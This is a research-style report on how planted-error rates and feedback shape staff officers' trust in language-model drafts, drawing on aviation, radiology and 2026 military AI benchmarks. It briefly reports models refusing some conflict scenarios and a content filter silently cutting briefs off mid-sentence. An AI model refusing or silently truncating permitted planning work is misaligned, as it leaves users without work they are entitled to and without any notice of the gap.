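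The effect could be large for an officer who puts great weight on missed errors. The captain discussed earlier believes that 20% of drafts are wrong and that a missed error is 12.25 times as bad as a needless rejection. In 1,000 drafts, she sends back 19 wrong ones and 323 correct ones, and misses one error. If she assumes that every draft she sent back was wrong, and the missed error comes to light, she will think the model was wrong in 34% of its drafts. Her experience in the unit would then seem to show that the course had understated the model's error rate.

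That is an extreme case, because an officer who reworks a draft from the division's order will sometimes discover that the model was right. But even if she discovered this for half of the correct drafts she rejected, the model would still appear to be wrong in about 18% of its drafts. That is close to the 20% she learned on the course, so her estimate would barely change however long she served.

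With the mark at 1.69, which suits a captain who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the problem is much smaller. She rejects about 57 drafts in 1,000, so even if she never learns that any of them were correct, the model appears to be wrong in only about 6% of drafts. As her estimate of the error rate falls, she rejects fewer correct drafts, which lowers the estimate further, so the distortion would mostly correct itself. Officers who object most readily are the most at risk of keeping a false expectation.

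Too much trust does not always correct itself either. If a deadline in a draft is six hours too late, the unit may blame the delay on traffic and never trace it to the model. The asymmetry exists only where missed errors are discovered more often than needless rejections. This is more likely when the error is a wrong crossing than when it is a wrong figure in an annex.

One-sided feedback also shifts people's criteria when an experimenter arranges it. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which Kunar and colleagues gave observers exaggerated reports of how many cancers they had missed. The observers became so ready to report cancer that the usual effect of rarity reversed. In a unit, feedback could mislead even if every report were true. A commander who brings up every missed error at the evening meeting, but never hears about the correct drafts his staff rewrote, would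 push them in the same direction.

The experiments on learning an aid's reliability can't show how much selective feedback slows learning. Strickland and colleagues told their participants the right answer for every ship, including those where they had rejected the aid's advice. The two learning models give a rough minimum for the delay, because they count only drafts whose outcome the captain learns. If she learns the outcome of one draft in ten, chosen at random, the 43 drafts become about 430 and the 400 become 4,000. At four drafts a day, that is about 107 or 1,000 working days. If the outcomes she hears about are mostly her missed errors, it would take longer.

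An officer who has stopped using the model gets no new evidence, so her estimate stays the same after the course even if a later version is better. For officers who still use it, someone else could recheck a sample of the drafts they reject and tell them the results. For the strict captain, who rejects 342 of 1,000 drafts, a one-in-ten sample would be 34 drafts and take nearly six hours to recheck. About 32 of them would turn out to be correct.

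## How do people behave when they expect planted errors?

People usually search longer when they expect to find something, so a test they know about can overstate how well they will check on duty. In one experiment, airline pilots handled emergencies well when they knew what was coming and much less well when they didn't. Experienced radiologists, however, spent longer on X-rays when they expected more disease but were no more accurate.

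### Three kinds of knowledge

The captain may know that her course contains planted errors but not when to expect them. She may instead know that a test is under way, or that the draft in front of her contains a planted error.

A simple model by Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability in searching*, helps to show how these differ. Let π be the chance, in the captain's view, that a draft contains an error before she starts reading. Let p be the share of the draft she has checked without finding one. If the error could be anywhere and she would recognise it on reaching it, the chance that the draft still contains one is

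(1 − p)π / (1 − pπ).

Suppose she stops reading when this chance falls to 1%. If she expects 2% of drafts to be wrong, she stops about halfway through. If she knows the course contains planted errors and expects 20% of drafts to be wrong, she reads 96% of the draft.

Knowing she is being tested can have a similar effect, even if she still expects only 2% of drafts to be wrong. Missing an error is more embarrassing with an instructor watching, so she may want to be surer before she stops reading. If she reads until the chance of a remaining error is 0.1% instead of 1%, she covers 95% of the draft. She may also put her other work aside. If tests happen only in marked sessions, she learns when she can safely relax.

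If she knows that this draft contains a planted error, π is 1 and the formula gives 1 however much she has read, so she keeps reading until she finds the error. Her success shows that she can find an error when she knows there is one, but on duty she must first decide whether to search a draft at all. She may also stop as soon as she finds the planted error and miss one that the model made.

### Pilots who know what is coming

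Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, often in a form they have seen many times. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams examined whether this practice prepares pilots for real emergencies. They linked the question to fatal crashes in which pilots did not apply skills they had learned in training.

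Casner, Geven and Williams presented 18 airline pilots with three events from their regular training: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each event both in its familiar training form and unexpectedly. They responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected events were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot.

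A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises responding to the failure but gets little practice in recognising it. A staff instructor creates the same problem by giving a captain a draft and asking her to find the inverted phase line. She may become very good at this exercise without becoming more likely to look for inverted phase lines when she is working in her unit.

Less predictable practice may help. Dutch researchers had 20 airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Half knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and practised the same failure several times in a row. The others knew only that something would fail, and practised a mix of failures with varied wind and timing.

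All the pilots then flew a test in which an engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had known what to expect. The more successful group had been slower to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two kinds of training by that speed would have picked the worse one.

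The experiment supports varied and unpredictable practice, but it can't show how much the unpredictability contributed, because it changed both together. The test also took place in the same session as the practice, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts. The groups did not differ reliably in how quickly they named the failures, so the benefit seems to have come from better understanding of how to fly the damaged aircraft, whereas the captain's main difficulty is noticing that anything is wrong.

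An experiment with autopilot failures is closer to her task, because an autopilot is an aid. Van Leeuwen (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training to Deal with Automation Surprises*, trained 20 private pilots on the same failures, but told only half of them in advance what would happen. The pilots who had to work out the problems later responded somewhat faster to new failures, while those who had been told did somewhat better when a failure from training came up again.

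Neither difference was statistically significant, but an experiment with ten people in each group would detect a true effect of the size van Leeuwen observed less than one time in five. The result does not show whether surprise in training helps people deal with a failing aid.

### Radiologists who expect more disease

People in the pilot experiments could know in advance which failure to expect and when. Medical imaging researchers have tested the effect of less specific knowledge by changing only how many abnormal images radiologists expected.

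In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) asked 22 experienced radiologists to look for lesions in 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which were abnormal. Each radiologist read the set twice. Before one reading, the researchers told the first group that 9 of the images were abnormal, and before the other, they said 15 were. For the second group, the numbers were 15 and 22. They told the third group 15 before one reading and gave no number before the other.

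When radiologists expected more abnormal images, they moved their eyes more and spent longer on each image, but Reed and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. Their accuracy measure reflects only sensitivity, so a shift in the radiologists' criterion for calling an image abnormal could have gone undetected. Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a news report on the experiment, says the researchers had expected more false alarms at high stated rates and more misses at low ones, but their results did not support this.

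Fanshawe compared reading times from two of Reed's studies, using only the normal images so that finding a lesion could not cut the search short. Radiologists spent about 8 to 10 seconds on each image when they believed that 30% of the set was abnormal, but about 15 seconds on the same images when they believed 50% was, and 17 to 18 seconds at 73%.

Fanshawe estimates that the times are consistent with radiologists checking about half of the possible locations at the lowest expected rate and nearly all at the highest. But if they had left half of each image unsearched, they should have missed many more lesions, and Reed and colleagues found no sign of that. The radiologists may have spent some of the extra time rechecking locations. A longer reading time during a test is likewise weak evidence that the captain is catching more errors.

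Littlefair, Brennan and Reed also found that radiologists searched longer when they expected more disease (*Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists When Looking for Pulmonary Nodules?*). According to Health Imaging, a later study by Reed's group found that expectations changed radiologists' confidence ratings as well as their search, particularly for normal images. The evidence on accuracy is less consistent than the evidence on search time. In another experiment, radiologists who expected more abnormalities raised more false alarms without finding more disease.

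Expectations had a clearer effect on accuracy when students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) changed one sentence of the instructions. They told 45 students that each display would contain one or two targets, which was true, and 39 others that it would contain up to two, which implied that some displays had none. Neither group received feedback.

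The students who thought a display might be empty gave up sooner, found fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms throughout the experiment. Cox and colleagues explain this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who expect few targets stop early, find few, and take this as confirmation. The researchers tested one group after the other instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, telling trainees in a course briefing that "some drafts may contain errors" could lead to a different amount of checking than telling them that "some drafts contain errors", even if the drafts are the same.

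The students had little experience, while Reed's radiologists had established habits and perhaps enough time to find the lesions whatever rate they expected. Reed and colleagues could also have missed a modest change in accuracy, because each group had only seven or eight radiologists. An officer who is new to checking AI drafts may behave more like the students, even if she has years of experience with orders.

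### The same people at work and in a test

Comparing people's test results with their own routine work is a more direct way to find out what a test shows. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared how nine radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and later in a laboratory. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic, and their results there varied less from person to person.

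This suggests that people don't always try harder in a test. A missed cancer harms a patient in the clinic but only lowers a score in the laboratory. Similarly, a captain may check a classroom draft less carefully than a real one because no troops will act on it.

Another explanation is that the radiologists had better information in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis there but not in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues kept the information as similar as they could. Ten expert readers each judged again, as a test, 200 mammograms from their own past work. They did not know the study's aim or how many images were abnormal.

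On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, agreement between the readers' test decisions and their earlier clinical decisions was 0.72 to 0.73 when they could see the patient's previous mammograms, and 0.69 when they could not. When five other readers read one set twice under identical test conditions, agreement between their first and second readings was only 0.77, so most of the disagreement between clinic and test was probably ordinary inconsistency.

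The readers also seemed to catch more cancers in the test, although the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of images could explain part of the difference, because Soh and colleagues intended half of the cancers in each set to be ones that the reader had missed in the clinic. People who reread so many of their own past misses are likely to catch some of them the second time, wherever they read them. Trainers who build a test from drafts that the captain got wrong should expect the same kind of improvement, even if she has learned nothing.

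Where people take a test may matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 335 Australian radiologists who read test sets of mammograms at a workshop or at their own clinics, and found no significant overall difference. But the radiologists at the clinics were also reading a test set. Moving a staff test from the classroom to the command post will not make it resemble routine work if everyone still knows it is a test.

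Average results can also hide differences between individuals. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study by Rutter and Taplin in which 27 radiologists read a test set of 113 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. Radiologists who recognised more of the normal images in the test tended to do so in the clinic too (correlation 0.41). Rutter and Taplin found no evidence of such a link for the share of cancers they caught. If staff tests work in the same way, they may help identify officers who reject too many correct drafts but not officers who miss errors on duty.

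### Guessing what the trainers want

In a 1962 paper, the psychiatrist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that participants use to guess an experiment's purpose. They may then do what they think the researcher wants. Orne found that people would put up with a great deal if they believed it served a purpose. In one of his studies, they added up columns of numbers for hours and tore up each completed sheet, apparently because they thought the task was a test of endurance.

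Officers in a staff exercise know that controllers insert events to see how the staff reacts. If the captain receives an AI draft in an exercise about AI, she can guess that some of the drafts are wrong and that the controllers want her to object. She may check more than she would on duty, or check more visibly, for instance by phoning division about a phase line she would normally look up herself. A log of her actions would then show what she believes a careful officer should do, which may differ from what she does when nobody is studying her.

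Expecting inserted events can also make people object less. Exercises contain accidental mistakes, such as a bridge that appears in one document but not on the map, and experienced officers learn to ignore them. The captain may notice an impossible crossing time in a draft, blame the exercise's writers, and carry on. If instructors count this as a missed error, they will underestimate her ability to find errors. They can only learn why she didn't object by asking her afterwards.

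Planted errors may also look different from the model's own. Software at some airports adds fictional weapons to the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. These sometimes have visible flaws, and a trainer's clumsy edit could leave similar flaws in a draft. Officers would then learn to recognise the trainer's edits, which won't help them find the model's errors after training.

Researchers try to hide the purpose of a test, as the Berlin group did with its question about trust in AFIRA. Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) took more precautions in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures in Highly Automated Fourth Generation Aircraft*. They invited 20 Airbus pilots to an "observation study" without revealing that it involved a fuel leak, which failures in the automated fuel system made hard to diagnose. They mentioned a harmless hydraulic fault in the preflight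 briefing to distract the crews. They also completed all sessions within a week so that pilots had less time to tell each other about the scenario.

Such precautions can hide the event, but people still know they are being observed. The pilots knew they were in a simulator, and an observer sat behind them in the cockpit. An exercise controller can likewise hide which draft is wrong, but the captain will still know she is in an exercise.

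### Announcing or hiding the errors

When trainers announce that some drafts contain planted errors, trainees read more suspiciously than they will on duty. Keeping the errors secret makes their behavior more natural, but it also has drawbacks.

A captain who discovers that her instructors secretly altered her drafts may start to suspect everything else they give her, including the division's order she is supposed to check the drafts against. She may also feel that they meant to embarrass her, especially if the result affects her grade. How much of her trust they would lose is a matter of judgment, since the pilot and radiology experiments were not designed to measure participants' trust in the people running them.

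Secrecy can also damage trust in the aid. If nobody tells the captain that a trainer moved the deadline, she will blame the model for an error it didn't make. If the trainers tell her, she may decide that the model would never have made such a mistake. Trainers can reduce this problem by using errors that the model made in earlier drafts. They can then truthfully tell her that the model made the error and that they only placed it in this draft.

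Telling trainees that errors have become rarer may not fully undo what they learned in training. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, 48 students played firefighters who removed explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building. During training, an average of either two or six of the building's 25 cylinders were explosive. Before the test, the researchers correctly told the students whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same. Students who moved to fewer explosives still removed more harmless cylinders than those whose numbers stayed about the same.

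Whether to announce planted errors should therefore depend on their purpose. If they are for teaching, trainers lose little by announcing that the course contains more errors than the model normally makes, as long as they don't reveal which drafts are wrong until trainees have checked them. Trainees then still have to decide whether each draft needs correcting. The announcement also avoids presenting the training error rate as the real one, although the firefighter experiment suggests that this explanation will only partly work.

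Announcing a check defeats its purpose when trainers want to measure habits. They can still get general consent by explaining at the start of the course that some later exercises will include unannounced checks, and promising that the results won't affect grades. This makes trainees a little more suspicious, but they won't discover later that their instructors deceived them. The warning may have little effect if the check comes weeks later, in an exercise about something else.

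### A late first failure

A test of ordinary habits should come when the trainee has no particular reason to expect an error. Suppose the captain spends a week planning river crossings with a language model. She handles 30 correct drafts alongside her other work, and the 31st leaves out a restriction on fires. If she catches the omission, she was probably still checking the drafts after 30 correct ones. The false diagnoses at the end of the AutoCAMS sessions tested participants in much the same way.

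The trainers have to check the first 30 drafts and correct any errors, because otherwise the planted omission might not be the first failure the trainee sees. At an error rate of 2%, the model has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 30 drafts.

The test works only once for each trainee. Once the captain knows that a draft can be wrong, she reads the next one differently. In AutoCAMS, one early failure changed participants' later behaviour. A second surprise would therefore measure how she checks after a failure. Trainers might be able to run a second test using a different kind of error, since experience of missed alarms did not make participants check diagnoses more. But an officer who has just missed a deleted restriction may well become suspicious of the whole draft.

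Each trainee therefore gives only one result, so the test is useful only for judging a whole class. If half of 20 officers catch the omission, the standard error of that rate is about 11 percentage points. All the officers should encounter the omission at about the same time, because the first to find it will probably tell the others.

The surprise also has to come before any lessons with planted errors, or it is no longer a first failure. To find out whether those lessons change habits, trainers can give the surprise to one class before the lessons and to a similar class several weeks after them, so that no officer takes the test twice. If more officers in the second class catch the omission, the lessons have probably helped, although some of those officers may have recognised another test.

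## What is the real error rate of a language model on a military staff?

Language models have no single error rate that a trainer could match. In tests published in 2026, some models got fewer than 7% of questions wrong in most areas of military doctrine, while models analysing a mission missed two-thirds of the judgments that a staff would need to infer. The 2% in the running example is probably far too low for a long planning document. The rate can also change after the course, when a new model arrives or a war begins.

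### Twenty per cent of what?

Suppose the model cites the division's order 20 times in each summary and gets 1% of its citations wrong. About 18% of its summaries will contain at least one wrong citation, which the captain can correct in a minute by looking up the paragraph. Suppose it also drafts three courses of action, and one sends the bridging company to the wrong bank. Its error rate on that task is one in three, and fixing the mistake may take the staff all night. An average of the two rates would be accurate for neither task, so a trainer needs a separate rate for each kind of product.

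### Tests close to staff work

The lowest error rates come from questions with a known answer. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on doctrine, including rules of engagement and the treatment of prisoners. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and three other models answered more than 93% of questions correctly in most categories. Weaker models, such as Mistral 7B, mostly scored between 69% and 84%. Even the stronger models did worse on prisoners and on moral reasoning. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so newer ones may do better, but staff officers rarely need answers to test questions like these.

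*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tactical decisions in 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Three of the nine models scored the answers, using checklists written by experts in military law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the cases where a legal constraint applied. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31%. Because the scoring models helped to score their own answers, the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

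The test closest to the captain's work is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which covers mission analysis, the stage of planning in which a staff works out its tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks before it considers any course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as an intelligence summary and the commander's guidance. Twenty models read the documents and wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words. The experts also wrote a marking list of 1,257 items, most of them points that a sound brief should contain and the rest specific mistakes that it should avoid. Another language model, GPT-5.6, marked each brief against the list.

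| Task | Models | Share wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctrine questions** (*ARMOR 2025*) | Stronger models | Under 7% in most categories |
| | Weaker models | 16% to 31% in most categories |
| **Obeying legal constraints** (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 69% |
| **Mission analysis, all items** (Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues) | Muse Spark 1.3, the best model | 38% |
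| **Mission analysis, facts that one document states** | All models together | 42% |
| **Mission analysis, judgments that the writer must infer** | All models together | 67% |

Part of this spread comes from how strict each test is. The mission-analysis test had no briefs by human planners for comparison, so a brief that falls 38% short might still be better than one from a tired staff.

In a rough classification, 60% of the failures were outright omissions, less than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, and 28% were unclassified. In one scenario, a table named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but called them only "willing regional partners". A staff could not plan from that phrase, but nothing in it would make the captain suspicious.

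### The share of drafts that are wrong

Trainers need to know what share of drafts contain a serious error, and the mission-analysis results allow a rough estimate. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the listed mistakes, averaging 3.1 per brief, 1.4 of them critical. If critical mistakes were spread randomly across briefs, about 75% of its briefs would contain at least one.

Human planners might put the figure much lower. Four of them marked some of the items from the briefs. Among 22 verdicts on critical mistakes, GPT-5.6 found the mistake in 10 cases, and a majority of the planners found it in 2. If GPT-5.6 overcounted fivefold throughout, only about a quarter of Astra's briefs would contain a critical mistake. The sample is tiny, and part of the gap may be due to confusing wording in some items, which the researchers later corrected.

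On this evidence, the same model could be wrong in a quarter of its drafts or in three-quarters, depending on who marks them. Both figures are higher than the 20% error rate on the captain's course, so for mission analysis that course might show trainees too few errors, even though 20% looks inflated beside a 2% rate. The 2% could still be realistic for a simpler product, such as a list of unit designations. Some of the critical mistakes also might not change what any subordinate unit does.

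### Prompts, documents and versions

A length limit can affect the quality of a brief as much as the choice of model. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the 3,000-word limit, GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.123 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1. Under the limit, the newer GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4 by 0.115. A commander who insists on two pages may therefore cancel the benefit of upgrading the model. More computing time for reasoning made no consistent difference.

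Trainers could check the effect of their own prompts by comparing versions of the same request, as *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) did. It gave 19 models three versions of a request for a one-sentence summary, including one that told the model to report only what the document stated.

The source documents also affect the error rate. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that summaries stray further from their sources when the content is complex, and further still when the model works across languages, as it might on an allied staff. It also cites earlier work in which up to 27% of generated facts contained fabrications. That figure can't serve as the rate for a current model because it is a maximum and comes from older work.

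*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that in book-length summaries, sentences unrelated to any key fact were especially likely to contain made-up information. The effect was strongest for narrative, and a division order isn't narrative. If the effect carries over to orders, errors will be concentrated in the side details that the captain reads least carefully.

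Military trials don't always produce an error rate. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) judged Copilot's performance on language tasks such as summarising "promising", but a trainer can't work out from that how many errors to plant.

Any measured rate also goes out of date quickly. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in January and February 2026, but the mission-analysis test, published that October, included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Armies may also adapt a model to their own material. In *SALUTE* (2026), a model that researchers adapted for defence outperformed two versions of the general-purpose Qwen3-8B on all eight types of task. A course that plants last year's typical errors could leave officers looking for mistakes the current model no longer makes.

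### From peacetime to war

Models do worse in harder tactical situations. Li and colleagues scored the quality of each decision from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.94 in open terrain and 0.80 in cities. It scored 0.95 when the two sides were fairly evenly matched and 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong as the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.88 to 0.60 in the same comparison. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios.

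A staff that loses its network connection may have to fall back on a small model on a local computer. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the law fell from 31% to 7.5% when researchers compressed it to suit weaker hardware.

Whether a model answers can also depend on where the war is. The commercial models refused to answer scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused comparable scenarios from the former Soviet Union. In the mission-analysis test, a content filter cut off every brief by Claude Fable 5.1 on one crisis and four of five on another. The text stopped mid-sentence without explanation. A staff that always exercises against a fictional enemy might not discover such a filter until it needs a real plan.

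An enemy can also feed the model false material. Some documents in the mission-analysis test contained traps, such as an unconfirmed report that a careless writer would treat as fact. By GPT-5.6's marking, models made the listed mistake 35% of the time when a single document stated the trap plainly. The experts who wrote those documents labeled unconfirmed reports as unconfirmed, but an enemy would make a false report look confirmed. The captain's usual check would not catch the error, because a draft that repeats a false report agrees with its source.

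### "It might be worse"

Trainers have a reason to plant more errors than the peacetime rate suggests, because a staff may work in unfamiliar or contested conditions more often in war. Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of drafts in familiar conditions and 10% in these harder ones. If 5% of peacetime drafts are written in the harder conditions, the overall error rate is 2.4%. If half of wartime drafts are, the rate is 6%. A staff that trained at the peacetime rate would then face two and a half times as many errors as it expected, when errors do the most harm.

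Without a limit, however, the same argument justifies planting errors at any rate. The wartime error rate might be 6%, 20% or 60%, and the possibility of a worse one gives a trainer no reason to choose one figure over another. The added distrust would lead officers to reject more good drafts throughout peacetime. A replacement model might also make fewer errors than the one they trained with.

Test results can supply a rough limit. When the forces went from evenly matched to very unequal, Claude Opus 4.6's shortfall from a perfect score grew from 0.05 to 0.24, nearly fivefold, and DeepSeek-V3.2's grew from 0.12 to 0.40, just over threefold. If errors in drafts multiplied by the same factors, a 2% rate would rise to about 7% to 10%. This calculation is crude because a shortfall in decision quality is not a share of wrong drafts, and no enemy was trying to deceive the models. But a trainer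 who argues for 20% should offer evidence of this kind.

Raising the overall error rate may also be the wrong way to prepare people for deception. In the AutoCAMS experiments, people learned to check for the kind of failure they had met but hardly checked for another kind. The captain would probably learn less about enemy deception from twenty wrong unit designations than from two convincing false reports.

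### Too few drafts to learn the rate

A staff can't easily measure the rate for itself. If the captain's section finds 2 wrong drafts in its first 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. If a new model then doubled the rate from 2% to 4%, the section would need to check about 480 drafts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At four drafts a day, that would take about 120 working days, and the model may have been replaced again by then.

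Even that assumes someone eventually identifies every wrong draft. Feedback on duty is patchy and one-sided (see the earlier discussion of rejected drafts), and for plans it may never come. A commander chooses one course of action and never sees how the others would have turned out. The chosen plan changes once the enemy reacts, and a poor plan can succeed through luck.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the error rate either. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four trained planners to mark 190 items, the planners split two to two on 26 of them. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. The planners had a written standard for each item, which the captain's section chief won't have when he tells her a draft was fine.

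### What military users do with AI advice

A course also has to account for how much officers trust AI before they arrive. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets later did. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

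Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge corrects this. But their study gave right or wrong advice at random, and the switching rate combines switches after either kind, so the fall to 16% could reflect better judgment or only a greater reluctance to change an answer. The participants were members of the public, and the study did not require military training.

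Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from this public survey. In the easier trials, the public group followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time, more than twice as often as the cadets, but the two groups failed to follow correct advice at almost the same rate.

The cadets' training may not be the cause of the difference. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. The difference remained after a statistical model allowed for practice scores, but the public had taken part three years earlier, and the groups differed in other ways. The cadets did respond to what they heard about the adviser, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way.

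*Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) reports a French experiment with military aircrew: 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators. In each of 64 trials, they had five seconds to choose between two aerial images of a possible target, one from a human controller on the ground and the other from an AI drone. The screen showed the reliability of each source as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

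| | Students chose the human's image | Operational aircrew chose the human's image |
|---|---|---|
| **Human more reliable** | 76% | 89% |
| **Equal reliability** | 60% | 71% |
| **AI more reliable** | 37% | 28% |

Both groups largely followed the stated rates, but the operational aircrew did so more consistently. At equal reliability, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human. The students' preference and the difference between the groups could both be due to chance. These results suggest that telling the captain the model's true error rate would affect her decisions, though it might not remove a general preference for human advice. The experiment can't show what she would learn from encountering the errors herself, because participants saw reliability labels but never experienced the reliability itself.

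The cadets and aircrew don't seem to trust AI too much, so a course that mainly adds suspicion could worsen the common problem of too little trust. But they were making quick judgments about pictures, whereas Jones and colleagues found that people rely heavily on a fluent language model from the start. Military users have also trusted automation too much in war. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The automated tracking and identification systems failed, and established practice was to leave them on their automatic settings.

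### Official training

According to Kahn and colleagues, every West Point cadet learns to work with AI tools and to think critically while using them. The academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it showed a way forward.

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training personnel to understand what their systems can and can't do, partly to reduce automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), whose case studies include air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy, also recommends training, alongside better design and procedures. Neither the declaration's provision on training nor the paper's description of West Point gives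 a planted-error rate that a staff course could copy.

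## How should a rate be chosen and corrected for?

No single error rate suits a whole course, because planting many errors helps trainees learn to recognise them but gives a false idea of how often they occur. Trainers can start with many planted errors, announce that the rate is about to fall, and finish with a longer block at the best estimate of the operational rate. They can also use arithmetic to correct a trainee's judgments and scores for an inflated rate. Researchers have tested parts of this plan, mostly outside military staffs, and the rest is a proposal.

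### Four aims

The suitable rate differs with the course's aim, which may be to teach the captain to recognise errors, to get her into the habit of checking, to show her how often the model fails, or to assess her.

| Aim | Rate that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognising errors** | High, such as 20% | She sees every important kind of error in a short course |
| **Forming the habit of checking** | Low and uneven | She practises checking after long runs of correct drafts |
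| **Learning how often the model fails** | The operational rate, such as 2% | Her experience matches what she will meet in her unit |
| **Being assessed** | Up to 50% | The test measures her catches and her needless rejections about equally well |

For recognition, trainers should first decide how many errors to plant. Two examples of each of five kinds of error make 10 wrong drafts, which is 20% of a 50-draft course but 12.5% of an 80-draft course. The longer course is better if there is time for it, because in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, a bigger gap between two prevalence levels went with a bigger shift in people's criterion.

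People learn from the error rates they see, though perhaps less than they should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Someone who took the observed rate at face value and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the difference.

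At a rate of 2%, the captain alone would see too few errors to learn much about how common they are. If twenty officers each read 50 different drafts, together they will see about 20 wrong ones in 1,000, and the instructor can post a running count. But the captain would only be told about most of those errors, and they may influence her less than the ones she sees herself.

### Many errors first, realistic practice last

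The plan for the captain's course could look like this:

1. She checks 50 drafts, 10 of them wrong, and the instructor goes over each one with her.
2. The instructor tells her that the trainers planted most of those errors, and that from now on about 2 drafts in 100 will be wrong.
3. She checks 100 drafts, 2 of them wrong, over several weeks of other planning work.

At ten minutes a draft, the 100 drafts in the last block take about 17 hours, so they have to be part of work she would be doing anyway. They may still not fully correct her expectation. If she leaves the first block expecting 20% of drafts to be wrong, and learns at the rates Strickland and colleagues measured, she will expect between 2% and 9% to be wrong after the last block.

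The closest test of this order of blocks used skin images. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analysed data from an app on which 803 people, many of them medical students, judged whether skin marks were moles or melanomas. Each block had 80 images, of which either 50% or 20% were melanomas. Participants either learned the right answer after each image or did not.

After a block with feedback and frequent melanomas, people were more willing to report melanoma in the next block, and they were less willing if melanomas had been rare. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block. The carry-over was small to moderate, but it was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it did not depend significantly on whether that block came minutes or days later. People's ability to tell melanomas from moles hardly changed.

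These results support putting the realistic block last, because the last block with feedback influences what people do next. They also suggest that a short realistic block won't be enough, since the effect of the previous block was still present after 80 images. However, the lower rate in this experiment was 20%, and nobody was checking an aid.

The results also suggest that a final block with few errors and full feedback could make the captain too reluctant to object, which is the low-prevalence effect that trainers wanted to avoid. Leaving out feedback altogether isn't a good solution, because Jones and colleagues found that people did not adjust to a language model's accuracy without it. Trainers could instead hold the answers back until the end of the block. Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that delayed feedback disrupts the learning people do without noticing but leaves deliberate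 learning intact. Delayed answers might therefore teach her the rate without making her as reluctant to object. This is a guess, but it would be fairly easy to test on a real course.

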